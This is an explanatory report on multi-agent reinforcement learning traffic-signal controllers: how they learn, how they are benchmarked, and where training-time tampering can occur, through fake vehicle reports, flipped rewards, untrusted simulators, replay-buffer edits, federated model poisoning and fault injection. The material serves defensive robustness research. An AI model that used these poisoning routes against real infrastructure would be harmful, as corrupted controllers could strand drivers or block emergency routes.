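# Robustness of multi-agent reinforcement learning controllers to training-time tampering and reward poisoning

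## How do cooperative traffic signal controllers learn?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Researchers have applied it to networks of traffic signals, with one agent at each intersection and a common aim of reducing congestion. The agents learn from vehicle counts, waiting times, and a reward, which is a score for each decision. Training-time tampering is any deliberate change to the rewards, observations, actions, messages or stored values during training, and it can change what the agents learn. Reward poisoning is the narrower case in which the attacker changes only the rewards. The damage can outlast the attack because the agents keep the behaviour they learned. How the damage occurs depends on what the agents compute and what they pass to each other.

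Most traffic signals today do not learn. A fixed-time controller repeats a timetable that engineers derived from past traffic counts. An actuated controller extends or ends a green when detectors register vehicles. Adaptive systems such as SCATS and SCOOT use traffic models to adjust timings across a network. Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, treat actuated control as the prevailing practice and justifiably criticize the many studies that compare learned controllers only with fixed timetables. Most learned controllers work out good timings from the consequences of their own decisions, without a traffic model.

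### One intersection

In the four-legged junction that Kwesiga and colleagues simulate, the agent receives a description of the junction, called the state, before each decision. The state includes the number of vehicles in every approach lane and how long each current green phase has lasted. A phase is a single movement or a set of compatible movements that receive green together. Other designs add queue lengths and waiting times. The agent then chooses an action, which here is one of eight pairs of compatible phases to serve next. A mask rules out any pair that would break a minimum green or a clearance interval. After the action has taken effect, the agent receives a number called the reward. The policy is the rule that turns a state into an action.

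A reward can be simple enough to work by hand. Suppose the designer pays the agent for relieving congestion:

reward = (fall in waiting time ÷ 200) + (fall in queue ÷ 40)

Before a decision, the vehicles at the junction have a combined waiting time of 300 seconds, and 24 of them are queuing. Afterwards the figures are 260 seconds and 20 vehicles. The 40-second fall is divided by 200 and the four-vehicle fall by 40, which gives a reward of 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. With these divisors, removing one vehicle from the queue counts as much as cutting waiting time by five seconds. A bad decision produces a negative reward. If waiting time grew from 260 to 300 seconds and the queue from 20 to 26 vehicles, the agent would receive −0.35. The learning rule includes no check that the waiting time really fell, so a false reward of 0.3 has the same effect on the agent's learning as a true one.

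An agent that chased the largest immediate reward might starve a side street and pay for it minutes later. Designers therefore have it maximise the discounted return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. *Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Applied to Multi-intersection Traffic Signal Control*, by Kwesiga and colleagues, uses 0.99, as do Ault and Sharon. At 0.99, a reward 100 decisions away carries about 37% of the weight of one received now. Discounting also explains why it is safe to reward controllers for falls in waiting. The discounted falls add up to the starting level of waiting minus (1 − γ) times the discounted sum of all later levels, so a policy that maximises the falls also minimises that sum.

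Q-learning is the classic way to find such a policy. The quantity Q(s, a) is the return to expect from taking action a in state s and choosing the best actions from then on. After every decision the algorithm corrects its estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the state that followed, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in that state, and α is a small step size. The expression in brackets is the difference between a fresh estimate and the old one. With the reward of 0.3, α = 0.1, γ = 0.9, an old estimate of 1.5 and a best next value of 2.0, the fresh estimate is 0.3 + 1.8 = 2.1. The difference is 0.6, so the updated value is 1.5 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 1.56. In each state the agent then takes the action with the highest Q, except that during training it occasionally chooses at random to try actions it would otherwise neglect.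 If 1.56 is now the highest value in its state, it is used to update the values of states that lead there, so a reward can eventually influence decisions made several steps before it.

A table of Q values is practical only for very small problems. The junction above has ten approach lanes, and if each could hold 0 to 20 vehicles, there would be about 17 trillion combinations of counts. A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table with a neural network that generalises from the states in its training data to similar ones. *Traffic Signal Control via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review of influential studies from the past decade, reports that DQN and its variants are the most widely used methods, largely because signal phases are a small set of discrete choices.

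The main alternative trains two networks. An actor outputs a probability for each action, and a critic estimates V(s), the return to expect from state s. The difference r + γV(s′) − V(s), or advantage, measures whether an action turned out better than the critic predicted, and training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the method Kwesiga and colleagues chose, discourages large changes in a single update. With their setting, the training objective does not improve further if an update raises the probability of an action with a positive advantage beyond 1.2 times its old value, or cuts that of an action with a negative advantage below 0.8 times. The reward affects learning here too, through the advantage and through the critic's training.

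### Many intersections

Junctions affect each other because a green light at one sends a platoon of cars to the next. The general model for this is a Markov game, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions and a reward function for each agent, and a transition rule that gives the probability of the next state from the current state and all agents' actions. The agents' rewards in a Markov game may conflict. Cooperative traffic controllers share one objective and each observes only part of the network, which makes their problem a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP).

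Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Traffic Signal Control*, model five consecutive intersections in Taoyuan, Taiwan, as a Dec-POMDP. The basic observation at each intersection is its current phase, the time elapsed in that phase and the vehicle counts on nearby lanes. The objective is the expected discounted sum of all the agents' rewards. Each agent picks one of nine adjustments to the next green, so a single controller for the whole road would have to search 59,049 joint actions for five intersections and nearly two quadrillion for sixteen.

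Splitting the problem among agents creates a different difficulty. With two agents, the world that agent 1 experiences follows this rule:

P₁(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ π₂(a₂ | s) × P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂), summed over a₂

Agent 1's environment includes agent 2's policy π₂, so that environment changes when agent 2 learns, even though the roads and drivers stay the same.

Suppose intersection A can release a platoon of cars towards intersection B. A's reward is 0.3 if B is green when the cars arrive, and −0.2 if B is red and the queue backs up. While B gives green 80% of the time, releasing the platoon is worth 0.20 on average. Then B learns to favour its side street and gives green only 30% of the time. The same action in the same state is now worth −0.05, so what A had learned about it is out of date. The standard proof that Q-learning converges assumes a fixed environment, so it no longer applies.

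### What the agents share

The simplest arrangement, independent learning, does not address this problem. Each agent runs its own Q-learning or PPO on its own observations, treats the other agents as part of the traffic, and exchanges no information with them.

Centralised training with decentralised execution uses more information during training than the agents will have once deployed. In MAPPO, the multi-agent form of PPO, the critic receives the joint state of the whole network, while each actor uses only its own limited observation. The critic's estimates can therefore reflect a jam that a long green at one junction caused two junctions away, and the advantages computed from those estimates are used to update the actor. Only the actors are deployed, so the critic affects traffic only through the policies it helped to train.

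QMIX also trains centrally, but it works with Q values. Each agent computes a value for each of its own actions, and a mixing network combines the values of the chosen actions into one team value, which the algorithm trains against a single team reward. QMIX constrains the mixing network so that the team value never falls when one agent's value rises. Each agent can therefore pick its own highest-valued action, and the combination also has the highest team value. However, a mixing network with this constraint can't represent some rewards that depend on coordination, such as when two adjacent signals earn 1 if both serve east–west or both serve north–south, and 0 otherwise. The best choice for each signal then depends on the other's choice. Coordinating signals for progression along a main road is a somewhat similar problem.

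When agents share parameters, they all use one neural network and differ only in their inputs. Data from every junction trains this network, which speeds up training and helps the method scale. The 2025 review cites a test of one such controller, MPLight, on 2,510 simulated junctions in Manhattan. However, a misleading record from one junction changes behaviour at all of them.

Agents can also communicate while they run. Huang and colleagues give each agent the observations of directly connected intersections, which keeps the input small as the network grows. *Traffic-R1* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model with 3 billion parameters as the controller, and its agents send each other written messages. Half of the agents decide first and notify their neighbours of events such as an approaching ambulance. The other half read these messages before deciding.

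In federated learning, each agent trains on its own data and sends its updated network weights to a server. The server averages the weights, usually in proportion to how much data each agent used, and sends the result back. The raw data, including vehicle counts and rewards, stays with the agents. This helps privacy but also means that the server cannot inspect the data that produced an update.

### Whose congestion counts, and in what units

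The designer must also decide how many intersections each controller's reward should cover. Suppose a decision improves traffic at intersection A by 0.3 but pushes cars onto B, where the reward is −0.5. Under a purely local reward, A's controller receives 0.3 and learns to repeat the decision. A neighbourhood reward that adds half of B's result gives it only 0.05. A team reward for the pair gives −0.2, which correctly discourages the decision. But team rewards become less useful as teams grow, because it is harder to tell how much each controller contributed. This is called the credit assignment problem. In a network of sixteen signals, A's contribution is one of sixteen terms, and ordinary variation at the other fifteen can hide it.

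The choice of measure also matters. Queue length is easy to obtain from detectors, but it doesn't distinguish a driver who has just stopped from one who has waited through three red lights. Waiting time does, and Ault and Sharon use the negative of the total waiting time of vehicles within 200 metres. Delay also includes time lost to slow driving. Kwesiga and colleagues subtract each vehicle's free-flow travel time from its actual travel time, divide the difference by a maximum of 300 seconds, and penalise the agent by the sum. Pressure is the number of vehicles on the incoming lanes minus the number on the outgoing lanes. With 12 cars arriving and 5 on the exits, the pressure is 7, and an agent that must minimise it receives a reward of −7. Because the exits of one junction are the approaches to the next, a local reward based on pressure includes some information about traffic at neighbouring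 junctions.

These measures can rank controllers differently. Huang and colleagues reward a weighted mix of travel time, waiting time, speed and throughput. In their peak-hour test, the controller with the shortest average travel time (231 seconds) had a longer average waiting time than another controller with an average travel time of 250 seconds. They also note that waiting times rise and fall with traffic volume whatever the agent does, so the reward is a noisy measure of how good a decision is even when every sensor is accurate.

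### Does coordination pay?

In Ault and Sharon's tests, agents trained together did not reliably outperform agents trained independently. They compared nine general-purpose MARL algorithms and several controllers built for traffic on four simulated networks based on Cologne and Ingolstadt. An independent DQN did significantly better than the three general-purpose independent learners, while QMIX failed to converge on any of the four tasks. In the larger Ingolstadt network, only independent methods converged. On a corridor in Cologne, where coordination should have mattered most, no method beat a fixed timetable.

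I would not judge centralised training by this result, because the comparison mixes several differences. The successful DQN had local rewards and a state representation made for road lanes, whereas the general-purpose algorithms commonly learn from one global reward. Ault and Sharon also suspect that QMIX suffered from default settings not tuned for traffic.

Huang and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison, since they held the training method constant and varied only what each agent observed. In the peak hour, average travel time was 243 seconds with local observations, 231 with neighbours' observations added, and 256 with observations of the whole network. In the off-peak hour, which the agents had not trained on, the times were 129, 124 and 119 seconds respectively. Adding neighbours' observations shortened travel in both periods, while observing the whole network shortened it off-peak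 but lengthened it in the peak hour. The study covered only five junctions on one road, so it is weak evidence for a general rule, but it fits the broader experience that sharing more information does not reliably improve control.

### Where the training happens

Nearly all of this learning happens in simulators. An untrained agent has to try bad timings to learn that they are bad. Kwesiga and colleagues note that training commonly takes thousands of simulated episodes. Huang and colleagues rule out training directly on real streets because of safety and cost.

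The simulated traffic used in training shapes the policy, and can leave it performing poorly in other conditions even without an attacker. When Huang and colleagues trained agents on peak traffic with constant turning ratios, the resulting policies did worse off-peak than a fixed timetable. Agents trained with randomly varied ratios did better. Kwesiga and colleagues likewise found that a controller trained on a single pattern of journeys performed worse when the pattern changed substantially.

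Controllers can also lose performance when they move from a simulator to real streets. In *Sim2Signal*, Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) trained controllers in one simulated environment and deployed them in a second, altered one that stood in for the real road. Performance fell whether they changed the sensing, the execution of actions, the traffic dynamics or the objective, and delays in carrying out the agent's chosen signal phase did the most harm. Some attempted remedies reduced performance further. Operators therefore have a reason to include field data in training.

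A controller can learn from logged data. The agent receives stored records of states, actions, rewards and next states, and updates from them without controlling any signals. This is safe for drivers, but the agent cannot try other actions to see what happens. If it overestimates the value of an action that rarely appears in the log, the maximum in the Q-learning update selects that overestimate, and no new data corrects it. Zou and colleagues use a related method for the first stage of their training. Their model trains on 3,000 traffic scenarios with actions that human experts had approved or corrected, and it receives an accuracy reward only when its choice matches the expert's. The second stage takes place in a simulated grid of sixteen intersections, with rewards based on queues and waiting times.

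The remaining option is online learning, in which a controller keeps updating its policy from live traffic. The controller would adapt to roadworks and new housing without more training in simulation, but every roadside detector would become a permanent part of the training process.

### How far learned control has reached the street

Reinforcement learning controllers have outperformed existing signal control methods in several simulations. Kwesiga and colleagues cut average delay by 11–32%, depending on the movement, compared with optimised actuated control at one hypothetical junction. *Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Signalized Traffic Corridor Control* (Shuvo, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) reports 4.9–19.9% less delay than actuated control on a simulated corridor calibrated with data from Coral Gables, Florida. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Simulation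 of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Traffic Signal Control in Toronto, Canada* (2026) describes a deep reinforcement learning controller that reduced vehicles' total time by up to 19% compared with the city's signal plan.

The 2025 review calls real-life implementations "significantly low in number", and Zou and colleagues write that field deployment "remains rare". Their own system, one of the exceptions, manages ten connected intersections in an unnamed large Chinese city, with more than 55,000 drivers a day. For six weeks, it alternated weekly with manual control by human operators. In the weekday evening peak, the average queue was 31.3 under the model and 34.5 under the operators, a reduction of 9.3%, and the longest queue fell by 4.4%. These results are encouraging, but each side had only about three weeks, and the comparison was with manual operation, not a well-tuned actuated controller.

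The deployed model also has limited autonomy. For routine traffic, it drafts a timing plan for the next day, which experts at the traffic authority must approve before it takes effect. Operators allow live adjustments only for incidents, and only under supervision. Zou and colleagues describe no further training of the policy on live rewards. Field data still influence the controller through a separate forecasting model, which trains on the previous 30 days of traffic and predicts the conditions the controller plans for.

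Other "AI" signals in the news may not use reinforcement learning. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026) describes a controller that has run one busy intersection since August 2025 and reduced time in traffic there by about 30%. The controller simulates the next moments up to ten times a second and picks the best of the allowed signal plans. The account doesn't mention a policy learned from rewards. Beijing Daily's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026) reports AI control at 19 intersections in the city's Haidian district. At 13 of them, average speed rose by about 21% and a congestion index fell by about 19%. That system generates some 200 candidate timing plans in 50 seconds, and the article doesn't describe it as reinforcement learning. In October 2026, People's Daily's *人工智能让红绿灯更聪明（唠“科”）* (2026) still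 described Beijing's AI signal control as a pilot.

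## How are the controllers tested, and how is damage measured?

Researchers study tampering with traffic signal controllers almost entirely in simulation. They train one copy of a controller on true rewards and another on false ones, then compare the two in identical traffic. The comparison can mislead if the chosen measure doesn't capture the harm, or if the difference is no larger than it would be between two copies trained on true rewards.

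### From road map to test result

To start a test, the simulator loads a network file, which describes the roads, lanes and signals, and a demand file, which lists each vehicle's departure time and route. It then moves every vehicle forward in small steps, often of one second. At fixed intervals it pauses for the agent to observe, act and learn, as *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (2025) describes. One pass through the demand file is an episode, commonly an hour of simulated traffic.

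The researcher then freezes the policy and tests it on traffic that was not used in training. The mildest change is a new random seed, which sets the simulator's chance events, such as when vehicles arrive. Harder tests change the demand or the roads. *A Graph-Based Control Interface for Traffic Signals on Heterogeneous Road Networks* (2026) trained three policies with different seeds on five small grids, then tested them on ten grids, one larger than any in training, under six traffic seeds reserved for testing. Kwesiga and colleagues ran each test for two hours and discarded the first 15 minutes, when the roads were still filling.

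### Simulators and a shared benchmark

Most experiments in this field use SUMO (Simulation of Urban Mobility) or CityFlow, which are both open-source and track every vehicle individually. Transport researchers widely accept SUMO, and it models more of real traffic, including pedestrians and imperfect drivers. *CityFlow* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2019) presented a faster program built for reinforcement learning. On a grid of 900 junctions, it ran 72 steps a second with eight processor threads, about 25 times SUMO's speed. Average trip durations in the two programs differed by at most 1.06% as traffic rose from 100 to 500 vehicles an hour. But trips lengthened only from 41 to 46 seconds over that range, so this is weak evidence that the programs agree in heavy congestion.

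Mei, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *LibSignal*, found larger differences between simulators. With one standard controller on a 16-junction network from Hangzhou, average travel time was 365 seconds in CityFlow and 255 in SUMO. Adjusting the settings raised SUMO's figure to 350. Learning can also succeed in one simulator and fail in the other. At one Cologne junction, after 200 training iterations, a PPO agent averaged 56 seconds in CityFlow and 1,134 in SUMO. An attacked controller therefore needs to be compared with an unattacked one in the same simulator, with the same settings.

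Researchers once tested on private scenarios, often tailored to their own algorithms. In response, Ault and Sharon's *Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks for Traffic Signal Control* introduced RESCO (Reinforced Signal Control), a public set of tasks that run in SUMO. RESCO includes a single junction, a corridor and a district from each of the German cities of Cologne and Ingolstadt, with traffic calibrated to those cities, and two artificial grids of 16 junctions each. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Joint Control of Traffic Light Signaling* (2023) points out that RESCO fixes every departure time and route in advance. Training and testing on the same RESCO file therefore exposes the policy to the same trips both times.

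### Baselines

Studies compare learned controllers with conventional signal control. RESCO takes its fixed timetables from the original city scenarios. Kwesiga and colleagues use a stronger baseline, actuated control, with timings they optimised separately for each traffic pattern using Synchro, a signal-timing program.

Max-pressure, the third common baseline, comes from data-packet routing in wireless networks, according to *sumoITScontrol* (2026). The controller calculates a pressure for each phase, here the number of cars waiting minus the number queued on the roads they would enter, and gives green to the phase with the highest pressure. Suppose 14 cars are waiting to go east–west, with 11 queued on the roads ahead, and 8 are waiting to go north–south, with 2 queued ahead. The pressures are 3 and 6, so north–south gets the green. A greedy rule that served the longest queue would instead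 send cars east–west into nearly full roads.

Max-pressure needs no training and no communication between junctions. It also guarantees what *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (2026) calls maximum stability, which means that if any controller could keep average queues bounded under a given demand, max-pressure can too. *Two-layer adaptive signal control framework for large-scale dynamically-congested networks* (2022) notes that the proof rests on restrictive assumptions. On real roads, a long queue can run out of space and block the junction behind it.

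These baselines are also useful in work on poisoning because they don't learn from rewards, so false rewards can't corrupt them. If a poisoned controller does worse than they do, it would have been better not to use a learned controller. Researchers should report several baselines, because the best one varies by city. In tests on five German cities, *A Graph-Based Control Interface for Traffic Signals on Heterogeneous Road Networks* found that the non-learned controller with the highest throughput was max-pressure in Karlsruhe, a queue-based rule in Mannheim, and a fixed timetable in Stuttgart, Heidelberg and Freiburg.

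### What the traffic measures miss

Five measures recur in this literature:

- **Average travel time** is the mean time from entering the network to reaching the destination.
- **Delay** is travel time minus free-flow travel time. The Highway Capacity Manual, a standard engineering reference, grades signalised junctions by average delay, as *Smart Traffic Signals* (2025) notes.
- **Waiting time** is time spent standing. SUMO's *TripInfo* counts the seconds in which a vehicle moves at 0.1 metres per second or less.
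- **Queue length** is the number of stopped vehicles, though definitions of "stopped" vary.
- **Throughput** is the number of trips completed in a given period.

Average travel time is the most widely used measure and the easiest to misread, because SUMO by default records a trip only when the vehicle arrives. Suppose 100 vehicles set out during a test. Under a clean controller, all of them finish, in 200 seconds on average. A poisoned controller gives a side street too little green time: 70 vehicles on the main road finish in 150 seconds, and 30 are still stuck after 1,500 seconds, when the test ends. The average over completed trips is 150 seconds, so the poisoned controller looks 25% better. The average over all 100 vehicles is at least (70 × 150 + 30 × 1,500) ÷ 100 = 555 seconds.

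Average travel time can also leave out vehicles still waiting to enter the network. When the entry roads are full, SUMO holds new arrivals outside and does not start timing their trips, so an average over admitted vehicles alone can reward a controller for keeping traffic out. Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues (2026), in *Learned Network Dynamics for Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control under Incidents*, tested controllers on 21 junctions in Ingolstadt with 4,240 scheduled vehicles. Max-pressure left an average of 193 vehicles outside, while their own controller left 12. They therefore measured each traveller's time from the scheduled departure.

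A third distortion comes from how SUMO handles gridlock. When a vehicle has stood at a junction for 300 seconds, SUMO by default moves it past the blockage to the next free road on its route. If a poisoned signal never gave one approach a green light, SUMO would move some of the stranded cars past the red. Researchers can disable this feature, as Mei and colleagues did, or report how often it happens. In Eclipse's *Teleporting Vehicle*, a mailing-list thread, a SUMO developer suggests tolerating such jumps in large simulations if they stay below 0.1% of traffic, which would allow four in the Ingolstadt test.

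For a fair comparison, SUMO's *Statistic Output* recommends totaling the time that all vehicles in the demand file spend on the road and waiting to enter it. Even this total somewhat understates the delay under a bad controller, because it excludes the time unfinished trips would take after the test ends.

The other measures also have limitations. Throughput cannot distinguish between controllers once all vehicles complete their trips. On a simulated 16-junction grid, Mei and colleagues recorded 1,473 completed trips each for controllers whose average travel times ranged from 134 to 228 seconds. Queue counts miss vehicles beyond the detectors' range. Nguyen and colleagues point out that where turning lanes are short, a controller that minimises the measured queues may hold cars further back, where the detectors don't count them.

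Delay is reliable when researchers compute it from whole trips, but some programs estimate it from current speeds instead. On a Cologne corridor in CityFlow, Mei and colleagues compared a PPO controller with another learned controller, MAPG. MAPG had the lower estimated delay (0.18 against 0.27), and its average travel time was only 17% longer. But it completed only 1,204 trips, compared with 2,792 for the PPO controller, so travel time and throughput need to be reported together.

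### How much do honest controllers vary?

The 2026 study by Kwesiga and colleagues shows roughly how much performance can change with no attacker present. They simulated an eight-phase junction where a main street, with two through lanes and a left-turn lane each way, meets a smaller cross street. They trained one model on traffic pattern A alone and another on patterns A, B and C. Both trained for 5,000 simulated hours, with the first stabilising before about 500 hours and the second after about 1,250.

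The 11–32% reductions in delay compared with actuated control came from tests on pattern A. They were smallest for eastbound through traffic and largest for northbound through traffic. Both models did about equally well, so training on varied demand barely reduced performance on this pattern.

The models performed differently on patterns they were not trained on. Kwesiga and colleagues scored the difference between two patterns from 0 (identical) to 1. Both models did well on pattern E, which is fairly close to A at 0.216. On pattern D, which is much further from A at 0.603, the single-pattern model caused more delay than actuated control for eastbound through and left-turning traffic, while the varied model beat actuated control on most movements. The study's conclusion that the varied model "consistently" outperformed actuated control is too strong, because the northbound and southbound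 left turns, with 60 vehicles an hour each, waited slightly longer under the varied model.

This is good evidence that narrow training can produce a poor controller without any tampering. It's weaker evidence that variety itself is the remedy, because the varied model had also trained on something more similar to pattern D, which is closer to B (0.349) than to A. The ten test runs for each pattern varied the traffic but not the training, so they don't measure how much the results would change with another training run.

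Other results suggest that performance can vary widely between training runs or within one run. In Ault and Sharon's benchmark, the MPLight controller reached an average delay of 78 seconds on the Ingolstadt district after 64 episodes, but the delay rose to more than 200 seconds as training went on, even though nobody had tampered with the controller. Researchers testing an attack could have mistaken this decline for the attack's effect. Reporting only the best episode, as the benchmark's main table does, would hide an attack that ruined the final policy.

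### Measuring the damage

The natural comparison for a poisoned controller is one trained on true rewards with the same algorithm, settings, roads, training demand and number of episodes. Both then run without tampering in the same held-out traffic.

loss = average delay of the poisoned controller − average delay of its clean twin

Suppose delay is 40 seconds under actuated control, 30 under a controller trained without poisoning, and 36 under the same controller trained with poisoning. The attack increased delay by 6 seconds, or 20%. But delay is still 10% lower than under actuated control, so a city that compared the poisoned controller only with its old actuated signals would see an improvement and keep the controller.

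Loss means little without the attack budget, which limits what the attacker may alter. A budget can cap the share of rewards changed, the size of each change, the sum of the changes, or the number of agents affected. Over 10,000 decisions, changing 100 rewards by 5 and changing every reward by 0.05 both add up to 500. The first attack alters only 1% of the records but may stand out, while the second alters all of them by amounts that ordinary noise may hide. A result under one kind of budget does not apply under the other.

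Some attackers want a particular behaviour more than general congestion. The attack success rate is the share of relevant decisions in which the agent takes the attacker's chosen action, and it must be compared with the clean twin's rate. If the attacker wants a side street held at red whenever the main road is busy, and the twin already does that 40% of the time, a rate of 90% reflects 50 percentage points of influence. For a backdoor, which stays dormant until a trigger appears, the change in clean performance also matters. This is the difference in performance from the twin when the trigger is absent. If it is small, routine testing would probably miss the attack.

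Time to recover applies when the agents keep learning after the tampering stops. It is the number of further episodes, with true rewards, before delay returns to within a stated margin of the twin's and stays there. The twin must keep training too. A frozen policy never recovers in this sense, although queues may drain when demand falls. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how well a fixed policy performs from a disturbed state once the disturbance ends.

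Network averages can hide local harm. If 60 drivers an hour each lose five minutes at one left turn while 2,000 others each save ten seconds, total delay falls by 2,000 seconds an hour. An attacker who wants to block one road, such as the exit from a fire station, could succeed even as average delay falls. Researchers should report the added delay at each junction and on each approach.

All of these figures must come from the true state of the traffic, because the attacker controls the reported reward. If a decision that deserves −0.35 is reported as 0.3, the training curve rises while the queues grow, because the curve now measures how well the agent earns the attacker's rewards. The true state is easy to measure in a simulator, where the vehicle records are separate from the reward channel. On a real street, investigators would need a source outside the attacker's reach, such as travel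 times from the vehicles themselves, since false detector readings would corrupt the queue counts as well as the rewards.

### A sound protocol

The number of independent training runs matters more than the number of test hours. Five trained controllers tested for 100 hours each provide five observations of what training produces, not 500. RESCO's learning curves use five seeds, and Ault and Sharon used ten in their study of cooperative algorithms. Nguyen and colleagues made 25 paired test runs on each network but trained only one model per method, and they state that their intervals reflect variation in the tests, not in training.

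If each seed has a poisoned controller and a clean twin, the researcher can simply compare the two. Suppose the poisoned controllers add 8, 14, 3, 11 and 9 seconds of delay. The mean is 9 seconds, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4 to 14, so the poisoning clearly does harm, although the size of the effect remains uncertain. The researcher should also decide in advance which saved version of each policy to test, so that one unusually good or bad episode doesn't determine the result.

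A fair comparison gives competing attacks equal budgets and competing defences equal training and tuning. Each attack also needs a random-noise control that changes the same number of rewards by the same amounts, but in random directions. This control is needed because traffic rewards are already noisy, and some learners cope badly with any extra noise. If random changes add 7 seconds of delay and the attack adds 9, the attacker's choices account for only 2 of those 9 seconds.

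A defence needs testing against an attacker who knows how it works. For example, a filter that discards any reward more than three standard deviations from the mean stops an attacker who makes a few enormous changes, but an informed attacker would keep every false reward just inside the limit and alter more of them. The test should let the attacker redesign the attack after seeing the filter, within the same budget, and should report how much damage the attack still does. It should also run the filter on clean data, because rare but genuine events, such as a crash that blocks two lanes, also produce extreme rewards that the filter could discard.

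## Where can training be tampered with, and by whom?

Training-time tampering changes what a controller's policy learns from, whereas a deployment-time attack falsifies the inputs or actions of a policy that has stopped learning. The taxonomy of machine-learning attacks by the U.S. standards institute NIST (2025) makes the same distinction. In that taxonomy, a training-time attacker may control part of the data, the model's parameters or the code of the learning algorithm. For a traffic signal, different people can tamper with each of these, from a driver with a radio transmitter to the company that wrote the simulator.

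### From the detector to the policy

The decision in the earlier example earned a reward of 0.3 by cutting the queue from 24 vehicles to 20 and the combined waiting time from 300 seconds to 260. The training program stores a record of the decision and its reward, and uses that record to update the policy.

An attacker can tamper with the vehicle counts. Some controllers get these from pavement sensors or cameras, which an attacker would have to reach physically or through the roadside network. Others rely on radio messages from vehicles, so an attacker needs only a transmitter and credentials that the junction accepts. Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026), in *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, point out that cryptographic protection fails once an attacker holds compromised credentials. Suppose the count after the decision includes 24 vehicles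 that don't exist. The queue seems to have grown from 24 to 44 when it actually fell to 20, so its part of the reward is −0.5 instead of 0.1, and the total is −0.3 instead of 0.3.

Someone who can edit the reward calculation doesn't need phantom vehicles. This takes write access to the training program or to the channel that carries the reward, which an employee, a software supplier or an intruder on the server might have. Such a person could simply reverse the sign. With a current value of 1, a best next value of 1, a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the two possible updates are:

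true reward: Q ← 1 + 0.1 × (0.3 + 0.9 × 1 − 1) = 1.02

flipped reward: Q ← 1 + 0.1 × (−0.3 + 0.9 × 1 − 1) = 0.96

If the agent values the other phase at 1.00, the true reward makes it prefer the phase it just chose, and the false reward makes it prefer the other one. Two true rewards of 0.3 would correct this by raising the first phase's value to 0.984 and then 1.006, but the agent now avoids that phase. If it explores at random in 5% of its decisions and has eight phases to choose from, it will try the phase about once in every 160 visits to the same state. The correction would then take about 320 visits, and training may end before then. Algorithms that average over many decisions are less sensitive to a single false reward. The PPO controller that Saleh and colleagues trained, for instance, collected 1,024 decisions before each round of updates.

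Action tampering leaves the reward correct but credits it to the wrong decision. For example, the agent chooses north–south, the equipment serves east–west, and the result is recorded as if north–south had been served. On the street, an attacker would need access to the link between the agent and the signal, but a simulator's developer already has that access. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) considers a developer whose simulator sometimes executes actions that the agent did not choose. Many robotics simulators return only the next state, and the user's own program computes the reward, so this developer can implant a hidden behaviour without seeing or changing any rewards. Traffic simulators give a malicious developer more ways to tamper, because they also supply the queues and waiting times that go into the reward.

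*Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) describes three other ways to falsify a training environment: changing a setting that governs its dynamics, substituting a similar but false model, and altering the states the agent observes. It describes the last as much easier than the other two.

Stored records are exposed to tampering for longer than live ones. A DQN keeps its records in a replay buffer and may draw the same one several times. If the false record above is drawn again, Q falls from 0.96 to 0.924. An attacker who can write to the buffer can see how a whole sequence of decisions turned out before choosing what to alter, whereas one who works through the simulator has to choose as the sequence unfolds. Rathbun and colleagues note that write access to the buffer often requires malware that can reach the training machine's memory. But when a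 controller trains on logged data, the log may be an ordinary file, and anyone who can edit it between collection and training can tamper with the records in much the same way.

Cooperating junctions also learn from each other's messages. In the earlier example, intersection A earned only 0.05 for pushing cars onto B, because half of B's reward of −0.5 was added to A's own gain of 0.3. If B's controller or the link between them falsely reports 0.5, A receives 0.55 and learns to keep pushing cars onto B. An attacker can also tamper with training without falsifying any messages. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) considers an attacker who controls only the behaviour of another agent in the environment. For example, a compromised upstream signal could hold back its platoons while its neighbour trains, and the neighbour's stored records would all be accurate.

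In federated learning, a compromised junction can send the server altered network weights without poisoning the data. NIST calls this model poisoning, a term it also uses for suppliers adding malicious code to a model. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) describes data poisoning as the more realistic threat because the attacker only has to influence the data, not control the learning algorithm.

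The last point of entry is the device itself. Someone who can open the cabinet can disturb the controller's power supply or clock so that its processor makes errors. In *Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning*, Slooff, Etim and colleagues (2026) assume such an attacker, who may target the reward calculation, the choice of action or the update that writes the new value into memory. Some of their controllers calculated the reward on the device, where a fault could corrupt it, while others received it from outside. The controller's software helped the attacker by signalling when the targeted function was running, which a real controller wouldn't do.

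### Why the training mode matters

How long a false report affects a controller depends on whether its policy is still learning. Suppose a sensor reports phantom vehicles and a frozen policy therefore gives a side street too much green time for ten minutes. Queues build up on the main road and take time to clear, but once the reports are true again, the policy responds to traffic exactly as before. If the same sensor also supplies rewards to a policy that is still learning, the agent updates its value estimates from false numbers and keeps those estimates after the false reports stop.

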